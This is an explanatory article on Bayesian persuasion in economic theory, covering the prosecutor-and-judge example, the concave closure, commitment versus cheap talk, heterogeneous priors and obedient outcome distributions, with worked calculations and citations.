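# Bayesian persuasion with a common prior: when a sender can gain from a stable outcome distribution

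## What is the persuasion problem, and what counts as a gain?

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory in which a sender (she) influences the decision of a receiver (he) by choosing what he will learn. At the start, neither knows some fact that matters to both, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a used car is sound. The sender cannot pay the receiver, threaten him or take away his options. She can only design the source of his information, such as an investigation, a product trial or a grading scheme, and he knows that she designed it with her own interests in mind.

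*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its name and standard form, using methods close to those Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had applied to repeated games. Others have since used the model to study school grades, bank stress tests, price discrimination and traffic routing, all of which appear in Bergemann and Morris's (2019) survey, *Information Design*.

Any theory of persuasion has to explain why a receiver would listen to someone he knows is trying to change his behaviour. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, calls this the central puzzle and compares several answers. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's answer, the sender announces in advance how her messages will depend on the facts and must then do as she announced. This is a strong assumption. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, weaken it by holding the sender only to the overall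 frequencies of her messages.

### The model

The unknown fact is the *state*. Before any message arrives, both players hold the same probability distribution over states, the *common prior*, and each knows that the other holds it. The sender picks a *disclosure policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. (Papers also call it a signal, an experiment or a test.) A policy may reveal the state exactly, reveal nothing, or do something in between, such as always reporting good news when the state is good and sometimes reporting it when the state is bad. Play then runs in this order:

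1. The sender chooses a disclosure policy, and the receiver sees which one she chose.
2. Chance draws the state from the common prior.
3. The policy produces a message, with the probabilities it assigns to that state.
4. The receiver reads the message, revises his belief and takes an action.
5. Both players receive payoffs that depend on the state and the action.

Bergemann and Morris stress that the sender commits before the state is drawn, and add that she need never learn the state. For example, a doctor can choose how precise a diagnostic test is without knowing the patient's condition, even though the result depends on that condition.

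Let Θ be a finite set of states θ and A a finite set of actions a. The sender's payoff is u_S(θ, a) and the receiver's is u_R(θ, a). The common prior μ₀ gives each state a positive probability μ₀(θ). A disclosure policy λ gives the probability λ(m | θ) of message m in state θ, and for each state these probabilities sum to one across messages.

The receiver's belief after a message is his *posterior*, and he computes it by Bayes' rule. The overall probability of message m is

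P(m) = Σ_θ μ₀(θ) λ(m | θ),

and the posterior probability of state θ after that message is the share of P(m) that comes from θ:

μ_m(θ) = μ₀(θ) λ(m | θ) / P(m).

The receiver then chooses an action that maximises his expected payoff under μ_m.

### Why posteriors average back to the prior

Bayes' rule leaves the sender a great deal of freedom, with one restriction. Weight each posterior by the probability of the message that leads to it, and add up:

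Σ_m P(m) μ_m(θ) = Σ_m μ₀(θ) λ(m | θ) = μ₀(θ).

When we average the posteriors over all messages, weighting each by its probability P(m), the P(m) in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels. The probabilities λ(m | θ) sum to one, so the average posterior equals the prior under any policy. Little explains that if the receiver expected the message to raise his belief on average, he should already have raised it. So if one message makes the receiver more confident of a state, another must make him less confident of it.

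The converse also holds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that for any finite collection of posteriors μ_m whose average, with weights τ(m), is the prior μ₀, the policy λ(m | θ) = τ(m) μ_m(θ) / μ₀(θ) produces exactly those posteriors and weights. This makes the model tractable, because the sender can choose directly among distributions of the receiver's posteriors that average to the prior, without specifying messages and tests.

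The sender therefore cannot change a rational receiver's average belief, but may be able to change the receiver's average action, because actions need not change in proportion to beliefs.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example has a prosecutor as sender and a judge as receiver. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge can convict or acquit, and gets a payoff of 1 for the just decision and 0 for the unjust one. If he believes the defendant is guilty with probability q, convicting gives him q on average and acquitting gives him 1 − q, so he is willing to convict when q is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, regardless of guilt, so her expected payoff is the probability of conviction.

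Suppose first that she discloses nothing. The judge acts on the prior of 0.3, which is below 0.5, and acquits everyone, so the conviction rate is 0.

Suppose instead that she commissions an investigation that always uncovers the truth. The judge convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, and the conviction rate is 0.3.

She can do better by blurring the evidence. Let the investigation return one of two messages, "guilty" or "innocent". It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also, with probability 3/7, for an innocent one. The remaining 4/7 of innocent defendants get the message "innocent". Then

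P("guilty") = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Half of that 0.6 comes from guilty defendants, so the judge's posterior after "guilty" is exactly 0.5 and he is willing to convict. His posterior after "innocent" is 0, since no guilty defendant ever gets that message. The posteriors average back to the prior, as they must: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The judge reasons correctly and convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though he knows that 70 percent are innocent.

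No policy yields a conviction rate above 0.6. The judge convicts only at posteriors of 0.5 or higher, so a conviction rate of c contributes at least 0.5c to his average posterior. That average is 0.3, so c cannot exceed 0.6.

With no information, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. Under the prosecutor's best policy, he correctly convicts the guilty (30 percent of cases) and correctly acquits some of the innocent (40 percent), so he is again right 70 percent of the time. The policy gives him information but does not make him better off, because the message "guilty" leaves him indifferent between convicting and acquitting. With full disclosure, he would be right every time.

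### What counts as a gain

The sender's *no-information payoff* is her expected payoff when the receiver acts on the prior alone. A disclosure policy yields a gain if it gives her a strictly higher expected payoff. The prosecutor's no-information payoff is 0, so full disclosure gains her 0.3 and the blurred investigation gains her 0.6.

To write this compactly, let v(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and responds to it optimally. A policy pays her Σ_m P(m) v(μ_m), and it brings a gain when

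Σ_m P(m) v(μ_m) > v(μ₀).

Her best payoff is the value at the prior of the concave closure of v, the smallest concave function lying nowhere below v.

The comparison is between averages over all messages, so it is more demanding than some everyday uses of "persuade". Little calls a single message persuasive if it moves the receiver to an action that is better for the sender than the one he would have taken uninformed. A message can meet this definition even when the sender gains nothing on average. In one version of Little's model, the receiver picks an action between 0 and 1, and his best choice equals his belief that the news is good. If the sender's payoff is that action, good news raises her payoff, but bad news lowers it by just as much on average, so her average payoff equals the prior under every policy. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) instead calls a payoff persuasive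 if it exceeds the no-information payoff, which is the comparison that matters for a gain.

At a posterior of 0.5 the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the figure of 0.6 depends on his convicting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver takes whichever of his best actions the sender prefers. *Bayesian Persuasion*, in its working-paper version (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2009), gives two reasons for this convention. First, the same rule applies at the prior, so a sender cannot gain merely because ties go against her when she is silent and for her when she speaks. Second, the rule guarantees that a best policy exists. If the judge acquitted at 0.5, the prosecutor would have to send the message "guilty" for slightly fewer than 3/7 of the innocent, so she could get as close to 0.6 as she liked but never reach it.

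In the original example, then, the convention makes almost no difference to the prosecutor's payoff, but it can matter much more in other cases. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) modifies the trial so that the judge can convict with either a life sentence or the death penalty. He is indifferent between them, while the prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from an execution. With a prior of 0.25, her best policy when ties are broken in her favour gives her an expected payoff of 0.5. If the judge breaks ties against her, the same policy gives her −0.5, and she does best by disclosing nothing.

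In that example, no belief makes the life sentence the judge's only best choice, so the sender cannot secure it with slightly stronger evidence. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional when there are finitely many states and actions. The sender's equilibrium payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties if every action that is ever optimal for him is also his unique best choice at some belief, and almost all receiver payoffs have this property.

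### Outcome distributions

For many purposes the wording of messages is irrelevant, and so are the posteriors. Both players care only about which actions go with which states, and how often. An *outcome distribution* records this. It is a joint probability distribution π(θ, a) over states and receiver actions whose state frequencies match the prior, so that Σ_a π(θ, a) = μ₀(θ) for every θ. The prosecutor's best policy produces this one:

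| | Convict | Acquit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Innocent | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The row totals are the prior, which no policy can change. The column totals are the frequencies of the two actions. The sender's expected payoff is Σ π(θ, a) u_S(θ, a), which here is the total of the "Convict" column. Without information, every entry in that column would be zero. Full disclosure would put 0.3 in the top left cell, 0.7 in the bottom right and zero elsewhere.

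A distribution can match the prior even though no disclosure policy can produce it. For example, a table in which everybody is convicted has the correct row totals, but the judge would refuse to convict everybody. A distribution is called obedient if the judge is willing to follow each recommendation.

### Full commitment, and why economists doubt it

So far the prosecutor has followed the policy she announced. The assumption that she must do so is called *full commitment*. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) separates this assumption into parts: the receiver knows exactly what information the sender set out to gather, the sender passes on everything she finds, and she cannot fabricate or misreport a result. If the prosecutor could investigate in secret, she might run several inquiries and present the most damning one. She would never report "innocent" if she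 could forge results.

*Cheap talk* is the other extreme, in which the sender knows the state and may send any message at no cost. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model in 1982. Under cheap talk, the prosecutor's gain disappears. If one message led to conviction more often than another, she would send it whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, so all the messages she uses must lead to conviction equally often. If that rate were above zero, every message she uses would have to leave the judge with a posterior of at least 0.5, and such posteriors cannot average to the prior of 0.3. The judge therefore always acquits. A general version of this result holds for any sender who cares only about getting a higher action, as Little proves.

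*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that when the sender can commit and gets her preferred equilibrium, her payoff is at least as high as in any cheap-talk equilibrium and is an upper bound on what she can get under any other communication protocol. The model is therefore useful even to a reader who finds full commitment implausible, because it shows the most the sender could achieve through communication.

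Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption as a fair approximation in some settings. US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test cannot hide the result. The assumption is also somewhat weaker than it looks, because letting the sender withhold a test result does not change the set of equilibrium outcomes, provided the receiver knows which test was run and the sender cannot forge the result.

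Those conditions often fail. Drug companies may run further trials after a medicine is approved, without registering them in advance. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, recall that Merck delayed releasing data from such trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Little finds commitment plausible for a media outlet's long-run editorial line, but much less so for a politician in the heat of a campaign. More generally, Lin and Liu point out that outsiders can seldom monitor whether a sender follows her policy. For example, a university may say that it gives A's only for excellent work, but an employer cannot check how it graded each student.

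The employer may well know what fraction of students received an A, however, since many universities publish their grade distributions. The employer would then catch a university that gave everyone an A, but not one that kept the number of A's fixed and gave some of them to the wrong students. Lin and Liu study this intermediate case, in which the sender is committed only to her message frequencies. They call a policy credible if, given how the receiver responds, no other policy with the same frequencies gives her a higher payoff. An outcome distribution is *stable* if a credible policy produces it and the receiver responds optimally.

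The question is when the sender can get a strictly higher payoff than she would by giving no information, first if she must follow the policy she announced, and then if the outcome distribution must be stable.

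## When does a sender who can commit gain from disclosure?

Under full commitment, the sender's problem is to choose posteriors μ_1, …, μ_n and positive weights τ_1, …, τ_n, summing to one, so as to

maximise Σ_i τ_i v(μ_i) subject to Σ_i τ_i μ_i = μ₀.

Write V(μ₀) for the highest payoff she can reach. She gains from disclosure exactly when V(μ₀) exceeds v(μ₀), her no-information payoff.

### The concave closure

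With two states, a belief is a single number, the probability of one of them, so we can plot v as a curve. If a policy leads to two posteriors, the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the curve. This is because the weights that average the posteriors to the prior also average the two payoffs. She gains if some such line passes above the curve at the prior.

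The function V is the concave closure of v. It lies nowhere below v, since she can always disclose nothing. It is concave, because she could first split the prior into two beliefs and then use the best policy for each, which pays her the average of the two values of V. And no smaller concave function will do. If w is concave and lies nowhere below v, then for every policy

w(μ₀) ≥ Σ_i τ_i w(μ_i) ≥ Σ_i τ_i v(μ_i),

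so w lies nowhere below V either.

For the prosecutor, v is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at certain innocence to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays at 1. Its height at a belief μ below 0.5 is 2μ, so at the prior of 0.3 it is 0.6, the same conviction rate as before. The sloped line meets v at beliefs 0 and 0.5, which are the posteriors that the best investigation produces. The prosecutor's gain is 2μ₀ at any prior μ₀ below 0.5, so it is largest when the judge is almost ready to convict. At priors of 0.5 or above, the gain is zero because the judge convicts without any evidence.

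*Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) gives an example in which the sender does better with partial disclosure than with full disclosure or none. There are two states, and the receiver has four actions. As the probability p he assigns to the first state rises from 0 to 1, he moves through the four actions in turn. The sender's payoff v(p) rises from 0 to 1/2 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises again to 1/2 at p = 3/4 and falls to 0 at p = 1. If the states are equally likely, she gets 0 by disclosing nothing, and also 0 by disclosing everything, because v is 0 at both ends. She can get 1/2, the height of the line joining the two peaks, by using two messages. She sends the first message with probability 1/4 in the first state and 3/4 in the second, and otherwise sends the second message. The receiver's belief then moves to 1/4 or 3/4, and her payoff is 1/2 at both beliefs.

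With many states the closure is hard to draw, but we need not draw it to confirm that the sender cannot gain. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that she cannot gain if and only if some linear function of beliefs equals v at the prior and is at least v at every other belief. If the prosecutor faced a prior of 0.7, for example, the constant function 1 would meet this condition.

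### Aumann and Maschler's earlier use of the method

Aumann and Maschler developed this method between 1966 and 1968 in reports for the US Disarmament Agency, written partly with Richard Stearns. The reports, published as a book in 1995, concern two players who repeat the same zero-sum game indefinitely when only one of them knows which game it is. Forges explains that a worry that US forces would reveal their information by using it prompted the work.

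Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example with two equally likely games. If the informed player always makes the best use of what he knows, his opponent soon works out which game they are playing and holds him to an average payoff of 0. He also gets 0 if he ignores his information. He does better by choosing one of his two moves at random at the start, picking the first with probability 3/4 in one game and 1/4 in the other, and then repeating the chosen move forever. His opponent's belief settles at 3/4 or 1/4, and the informed player secures an average payoff of 1. Aumann and Maschler proved that the most an informed player can guarantee himself in the long run is the concave closure of what he could guarantee by ignoring his information. One step in the proof is the splitting lemma, by which he can induce any beliefs that average to the prior.

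Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the two problems as mathematically analogous, partly because Nash equilibria in the repeated game "implicitly allow for commitment". Forges disputes that. The informed player in the repeated game knows the state and picks his own signal, so in equilibrium he randomises between two signals only if both are worth the same to him. A sender with full commitment doesn't face this constraint. Forges adds that persuasion corresponds only to the first part of Aumann and Maschler's argument. They also had to show that the informed player cannot do better than the concave closure, which is true only in the long run, since he can sometimes do better when the game is repeated a fixed number of times.

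### Concave and convex payoffs

If v is concave, it is its own concave closure, and the sender cannot gain at any prior. If v is convex and not linear, she gains at every prior, and full disclosure is a best policy.

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can commission a study to influence a politician. The state θ is the socially best policy. The politician loses (a − θ)² from policy a, so he sets a equal to his expectation of θ, which we can call m. The lobbyist loses the squared distance between a and her own target, αθ + (1 − α)θ*. Here θ* is a fixed and extreme position, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much her target responds to the facts. Substituting a = m and taking expectations gives

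v = (2α − 1)m² + terms linear in the belief.

The linear terms have the same average under every policy, so her gain from a study is (2α − 1) times the variance of the politician's posterior expectation m. If α is above 1/2, she maximizes that variance by funding a study that reveals everything, and if α is below 1/2, she funds nothing. The extreme position θ* does not affect her decision, because its average effect on her payoff is the same whatever the politician learns.

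This lobbyist never wants a slanted study, although industry-funded studies often favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that where slanted studies do benefit the sponsor, the audience is not fully rational, the sponsor can distort the results afterwards, or the payoffs differ from those in the example.

### A test based on preferences

Like the prosecutor's step function, v is neither concave nor convex in most problems where the receiver has a few distinct options. For these cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a condition that one can check from the players' preferences.

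Let a₀ be the default action, the one the receiver takes at the prior. Define

L(μ) = Σ_θ μ(θ) u_S(θ, a₀).

L(μ) is the payoff the sender would expect if she held belief μ while the receiver still took a₀. L and v are equal at the prior. There is *information the sender would share* if v(μ) > L(μ) for some belief μ. This means that if she privately came to believe μ, she would prefer the receiver to believe it too rather than act on the prior.

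Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 2 states that:

- if there is no information the sender would share, she cannot gain;
- if there is such information and the receiver strictly prefers a₀ at the prior, she gains;
- if the set of actions is finite, the receiver has a strict preference at almost every prior.

The first claim follows from the fact that L is linear in beliefs. If v(μ) ≤ L(μ) everywhere, then for any policy

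Σ_i τ_i v(μ_i) ≤ Σ_i τ_i L(μ_i) = L(μ₀) = v(μ₀).

For example, a prosecutor might get 1 whenever the judge makes a mistake. At the prior of 0.3, the judge acquits and is wrong with probability 0.3. At any belief q below 0.5, he would still acquit. At any higher belief, he would convict and be wrong with probability 1 − q, whereas an acquittal would be wrong with the larger probability q. This prosecutor has no information she would share, so no investigation helps her.

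The second claim needs a construction. Because the receiver strictly prefers a₀ at the prior, and expected payoffs change continuously with beliefs, he still chooses a₀ at every belief close enough to μ₀. Take a belief μ_h that the sender would share. Draw the line from μ_h to the prior and continue a little way past it, to a belief μ_l at which the receiver still takes a₀. There is room to do this because the prior gives every state a positive probability. The prior now lies between the two beliefs, so μ₀ = γμ_l + (1 − γ)μ_h for some γ between 0 and 1. A policy with these two posteriors pays

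γ v(μ_l) + (1 − γ) v(μ_h) > γ L(μ_l) + (1 − γ) L(μ_h) = L(μ₀) = v(μ₀).

The inequality holds because v equals L at μ_l and exceeds L at μ_h. The sender sometimes gets a better action, and the bad news that must accompany it is too weak to change what the receiver does.

The construction proves that a gain exists without finding the largest one. In the trial, the prosecutor could take μ_h = 1 and μ_l = 0.2. The weight on μ_h is then 1/8, so she obtains convictions in 12.5 percent of cases, compared with the 60 percent she gets from the concave closure.

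To see why the receiver's preference must be strict, suppose that the judge convicts on a lesser charge once his belief in guilt reaches 0.5, and on a full charge once it reaches 0.9. The prosecutor gets 1 for the lesser conviction and 1.2 for the full one. At a prior of 0.5, the judge is indifferent between acquittal and the lesser charge, and he chooses the lesser charge because he breaks ties in her favor. She would share evidence that raised his belief to 0.9. But any policy that sometimes produces such evidence must also sometimes leave his belief below 0.5, where he acquits, and the loss outweighs the gain. If she splits the prior between 0 and 0.9, for instance, she gets about 0.67 on average instead of 1. At a prior of 0.6, the judge strictly prefers the lesser charge, and she can raise her average to 1.05 by moving his belief to 0.5 with probability 3/4 and to 0.9 with probability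 1/4.

Priors like 0.5 in this example are rare when there are finitely many actions. The receiver is indifferent between actions a and b only at beliefs that satisfy

Σ_θ μ(θ)[u_R(θ, a) − u_R(θ, b)] = 0.

Unless the two actions give the receiver the same payoff in every state, this equation holds at most on a zero-volume slice of the set of beliefs. With two states, the slice is a single point. There are finitely many pairs of actions, and so finitely many slices, and a prior drawn at random almost never falls on one. So at almost every prior, the sender gains if and only if there is information she would share. When her payoff does not depend on the state, there is such information exactly when the receiver is not already taking her favourite among the actions he would be willing to take at some belief.

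The argument fails with a continuum of actions. A receiver who can adjust his action by tiny amounts is almost indifferent between his best action and nearby ones, so even slightly bad news makes him adjust. Inducing the belief μ_l can therefore lower the sender's payoff.

An example from Alonso and Câmara shows that the gain can then disappear. A politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new project, and her payoff is his effort a. His payoff is θa − a^ρ/ρ, where θ is the project's benefit to his agency and ρ is at least 2, so his best effort is E[θ] raised to the power 1/(ρ − 1). Let ρ = 3, which makes his effort the square root of E[θ], and let θ be 1 or 4 with equal probability. The politician would share news that θ is 4, but no disclosure policy raises her expected payoff, because the square root is concave. For example, the bureaucrat's effort is √2.5, about 1.58, without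 information and averages 1.5 under full disclosure.

If the bureaucrat could choose only among effort levels spaced δ apart, Proposition 2 would apply again and she would gain at almost every prior for which there was information she would share. But v would stay within δ of the smooth concave curve, so her gain could not exceed 2δ. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that there is no discontinuity as the set of actions grows, because the gain can shrink towards zero.

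### When only the expected state matters

With n states, v is a function of n − 1 probabilities, and its graph soon becomes impossible to draw. In many applications, however, the state is a number and the sender's payoff w(m) depends only on m, the receiver's expectation of the state. We can then plot w and its concave closure W however many states there are.

By Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 3, the sender gains if and only if W(m₀) > w(m₀), where m₀ is the prior expectation. The "only if" direction holds because posterior expectations average to m₀ under any policy, so no policy can give the sender an expected payoff above W(m₀).

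For the other direction, suppose that some expectations t_i with weights γ_i average to m₀ and give the sender an average payoff above w(m₀). For each t_i, let μ_i be a belief with that expectation. The weighted average of these beliefs, μ_a, has expectation m₀ but may differ from the prior. Because the prior gives every state a positive probability, it is a mixture of μ_a, with some weight κ > 0, and another belief μ_b, which must also have expectation m₀. A policy can therefore induce each μ_i with probability κγ_i and μ_b with probability 1 − κ, since these beliefs average to the prior. The sender's average payoff is above w(m₀) when the policy induces one of the μ_i and exactly w(m₀) when it induces μ_b, so the sender gains.

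The intermediate step through μ_b explains why the shortcut shows whether the sender gains but can overstate the size of the gain. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the state is −1, 0 or 1, the receiver sets his action equal to the expected state m, and the sender's payoff is the square of that action. So w(m) = m², and its concave closure equals 1 everywhere between −1 and 1. The sender can get 1 for certain only if the receiver always becomes sure that the state is −1 or sure that it is 1, which is impossible if the state is sometimes 0. Suppose the three states are equally likely. The sender's payoff is 0 with no information, and the shortcut gives 1. Full disclosure is best because w is convex, and it gives the sender an expected payoff of 2/3.

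*The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2026) starts from the well-known result that a distribution of posterior expectations is feasible if and only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. This means that no convex function has a higher average under the distribution than under the prior. In the example, the average of m² therefore cannot exceed the average of θ², which is 2/3.

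Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the shortcut to a firm that decides what consumers can learn from a product trial. A consumer buys if his expected match with the product is at least as good as his alternative. Suppose matches are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the alternative is worth 0.75, so nobody buys without a trial. The shortcut shows that the firm can gain and that its market share cannot exceed 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The true maximum is one half, because buyers' matches must average at least 0.75 and the largest group with that average is the top half. With the best trial, consumers learn only whether their match is in the top or bottom half.

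This trial resembles the prosecutor's investigation in two ways, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both hold in many other settings. First, if the receiver ever takes the sender's worst action, he is certain that it is right for him. Otherwise she could separate out the states in which he would do something better for her. Second, with finitely many actions, and apart from some knife-edge cases, he is indifferent between two actions at any posterior that rules out no state. If he strictly preferred one, she could weaken the evidence and send the good message more often.

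When the state has several dimensions, the sender may want to reveal one combination of them and hide the rest. Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, studies a state with two coordinates, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and a sender whose payoff is the product of their posterior expectations. The sender's expected payoff is 1/4 under either no disclosure or full disclosure. Wang proves that the unique best choice is to reveal only the sum of the coordinates. This raises the expected payoff to 7/24 because the two posterior expectations then rise and fall together.

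### When does the sender disclose more?

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that closer alignment between the receiver's interests and the sender's never lowers the sender's payoff, but it can raise or lower the amount she discloses, and it can reduce her gain from disclosure. Suppose the judge became willing to convict at a belief of 0.3. The prosecutor's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, but her gain would fall from 0.6 to zero, because the judge would convict everyone without an investigation.

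Curello and Sinander ask which changes in the sender's payoff lead her to disclose more, whatever the prior. They work mainly with the expected-state case and call a policy more informative if it spreads the receiver's posterior expectation more widely around the same mean. A sender with a more convex payoff has more to gain from spreading expectations out. Their first theorem shows that a change in payoff never leads the sender to choose a strictly less informative policy, at any prior, if and only if it makes her payoff "coarsely more convex", a loose notion of greater convexity. If the straight line between two expectations lies nowhere below the curve under the old payoff, the same must hold under the new payoff, and the line must be strictly above the new curve wherever it was strictly above the old one. Adding any convex function to the payoff satisfies this condition.

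The old and new policies may still not be comparable. Suppose the sender's best policy reveals only whether the state is above some cutoff, and her payoff then becomes more convex at low expectations. In one of Curello and Sinander's examples, she responds by revealing states exactly up to a point below the old cutoff and pooling all states above that point. The receiver learns more about low states, but he can no longer tell a state just below the old cutoff from one above it.

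The second theorem identifies the payoffs for which this cannot happen. A payoff has the "crater property" if, on every stretch where its curve is concave, then convex, then concave again, the tangents at the two ends cross at or below the curve. If the original payoff has this property, every change to a coarsely more convex payoff leads to at least as much disclosure at every prior. If it lacks the property, then for some such change and some prior, disclosure falls or the two levels of disclosure cannot be ranked. Both statements assume reasonably smooth payoffs. S-shaped payoffs, which are convex up to some point and concave afterwards, have no concave-convex-concave stretch, so they always have the property. With only two possible states, a coarsely more convex payoff always leads to at least as much disclosure, even without the crater property.

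Curello and Sinander's other results are mostly negative. They show that no change in the prior leads to more disclosure for all sender payoffs, at least among priors that spread smoothly over the whole range of states. If the payoff depends on several expectations at once, the crater property has no useful counterpart, and the second theorem holds only for payoffs that are concave or convex. One application of their positive results is to a regulator who designs quality ratings. Under standard assumptions on the distribution of producers' costs, ratings should become more informative when quality becomes more expensive to produce.

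### What the common prior rules out

The concave closure test assumes that the sender and the receiver agree on how likely each message is. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption. Their players know that their priors differ, but they agree on how likely each message is given the state.

Consider the politician and the bureaucrat again, now with ρ = 2, so that effort simply equals the bureaucrat's expectation of θ. Under a common prior, average effort would be the same under every policy and the politician could not gain. Alonso and Câmara instead give the players these priors:

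| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 | Expected θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The bureaucrat is already more enthusiastic than the politician thinks he should be. She would lose from full disclosure, because she expects it to lower his effort from 1.7 to 1.1. But she can run a pilot study that reveals only whether θ is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it is not, his expectation, and so his effort, rises to (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)/0.6, about 1.83. He thinks this second result has probability 0.6, but she thinks it has probability 0.9, so she expects the study to raise average effort to 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8.

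By the bureaucrat's estimate, the average is still 1.7, as it would be under any policy. The politician gains 0.1 only by her own estimate, and the model doesn't determine which of them is right. With a common prior, they would agree on the size of any gain.

The earlier methods still work after one adjustment. Let p_S and p_R be the two priors and let r(θ) = p_S(θ)/p_R(θ). For any policy and any response by the receiver,

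Σ_θ p_S(θ) λ(m | θ) u_S(θ, a) = Σ_θ p_R(θ) λ(m | θ) r(θ) u_S(θ, a).

A sender with her own prior makes the same choices as a sender who shares the receiver's prior but has the payoff r(θ)u_S(θ, a). The concave closure test therefore applies to this adjusted payoff.

In the pilot study, the adjusted payoff at a receiver belief q is the expectation of r under q times the expectation of θ under q. When the priors coincide, r is always 1, so the product is linear in q and the sender cannot gain from disclosure. When the priors differ, the product of the two linear functions curves upwards in some direction, and the sender can gain by splitting the receiver's belief along that direction, except when r decreases linearly in θ, which makes the product concave.

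With three or more states, such a straight line is a coincidence. Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender then gains for almost every pair of priors if the receiver's action depends only on his expected state and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. They also require that, for almost every prior of the receiver, a small change in his action would affect the sender's payoff in at least one state. The result depends little on the players' interests, covering the bureaucrat's concave effort for any finite ρ and even a sender who wants to make the receiver as badly off as possible. It applies to a continuum of actions, where Proposition 2 does not guarantee a gain.

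With two states, r always lies on a straight line, and the sender may be unable to gain under any pair of priors. In Alonso and Câmara's example, the receiver sets his action equal to the expected state. The sender's ideal action is at or below the low state when the state is high, and at or above the high state when the state is low. Any evidence that makes one player more confident of the high state does the same for the other, so the receiver raises his action when the sender wants him to lower it. She therefore prefers to give him no information.

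*Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal 2025) relaxes the common prior in another way. The receiver knows the distribution of states, but the sender has only data on how people with the receiver's preferences behaved after seeing messages from an unknown source. She considers every prior that could explain their behaviour and chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff across them.

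## Which joint distributions of states and actions can disclosure produce?

The concave closure describes the sender's problem in terms of the receiver's beliefs. We can also solve the problem without mentioning beliefs, by finding all the outcome distributions π(θ, a) the sender can produce and picking the one she likes best.

### The obedience inequalities

Suppose that each message simply recommends an action. After the recommendation a, the receiver's posterior probability of state θ is π(θ, a) divided by the total probability of a. He is willing to comply if no other action b would pay him more at that posterior. The total probability of a divides every term in this comparison, so we can multiply it away, which leaves

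Σ_θ π(θ, a)[u_R(θ, a) − u_R(θ, b)] ≥ 0.

An outcome distribution is *obedient* if it satisfies this inequality for every pair of actions a and b. Under full commitment, a disclosure policy can produce a joint distribution π if and only if π matches the prior and is obedient.

To prove the "if" part, let the sender recommend action a in state θ with probability π(θ, a)/μ₀(θ). These probabilities sum to one in each state because π matches the prior, and complying is a best response for the receiver because π is obedient.

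For the "only if" part, start from any disclosure policy λ, and let α(a | m) be the probability that the receiver takes action a after message m. The resulting joint distribution is

π(θ, a) = Σ_m μ₀(θ) λ(m | θ) α(a | m).

Adding this up over actions gives μ₀(θ), so π matches the prior. Now take any message m after which the receiver sometimes chooses a. Since a is a best response to that message,

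Σ_θ μ₀(θ) λ(m | θ)[u_R(θ, a) − u_R(θ, b)] ≥ 0.

Multiplying by α(a | m) and adding up over messages gives the obedience inequality for a and b.

This step merges all the messages that lead to the same action. Suppose an investigation finds a DNA match with probability 0.2, only a witness with probability 0.2, and proof of innocence otherwise. The judge's posterior belief in guilt is 0.9 after a DNA match and 0.6 after only a witness, and he convicts in both cases. If the report said only "DNA or witness", his posterior would be 0.75 and he would still convict. Messages that lead to the same action can therefore be combined, so the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove their version of the theorem in this way.

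### Bayes correlated equilibrium

The merging argument is related to the *revelation principle*, which in its best-known form lets the designer of an auction or a tax consider only schemes in which people truthfully report what they know. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the players' information is usually given in such problems, whereas here the sender designs it.

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) extends the idea to several players, who may have information of their own. In a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, each player privately gets a recommendation and is willing to follow it, given what he knows and if the others follow theirs. These equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise when the players have their own information and possibly more. With one player who has no information beyond the prior, a Bayes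 correlated equilibrium is an obedient outcome distribution.

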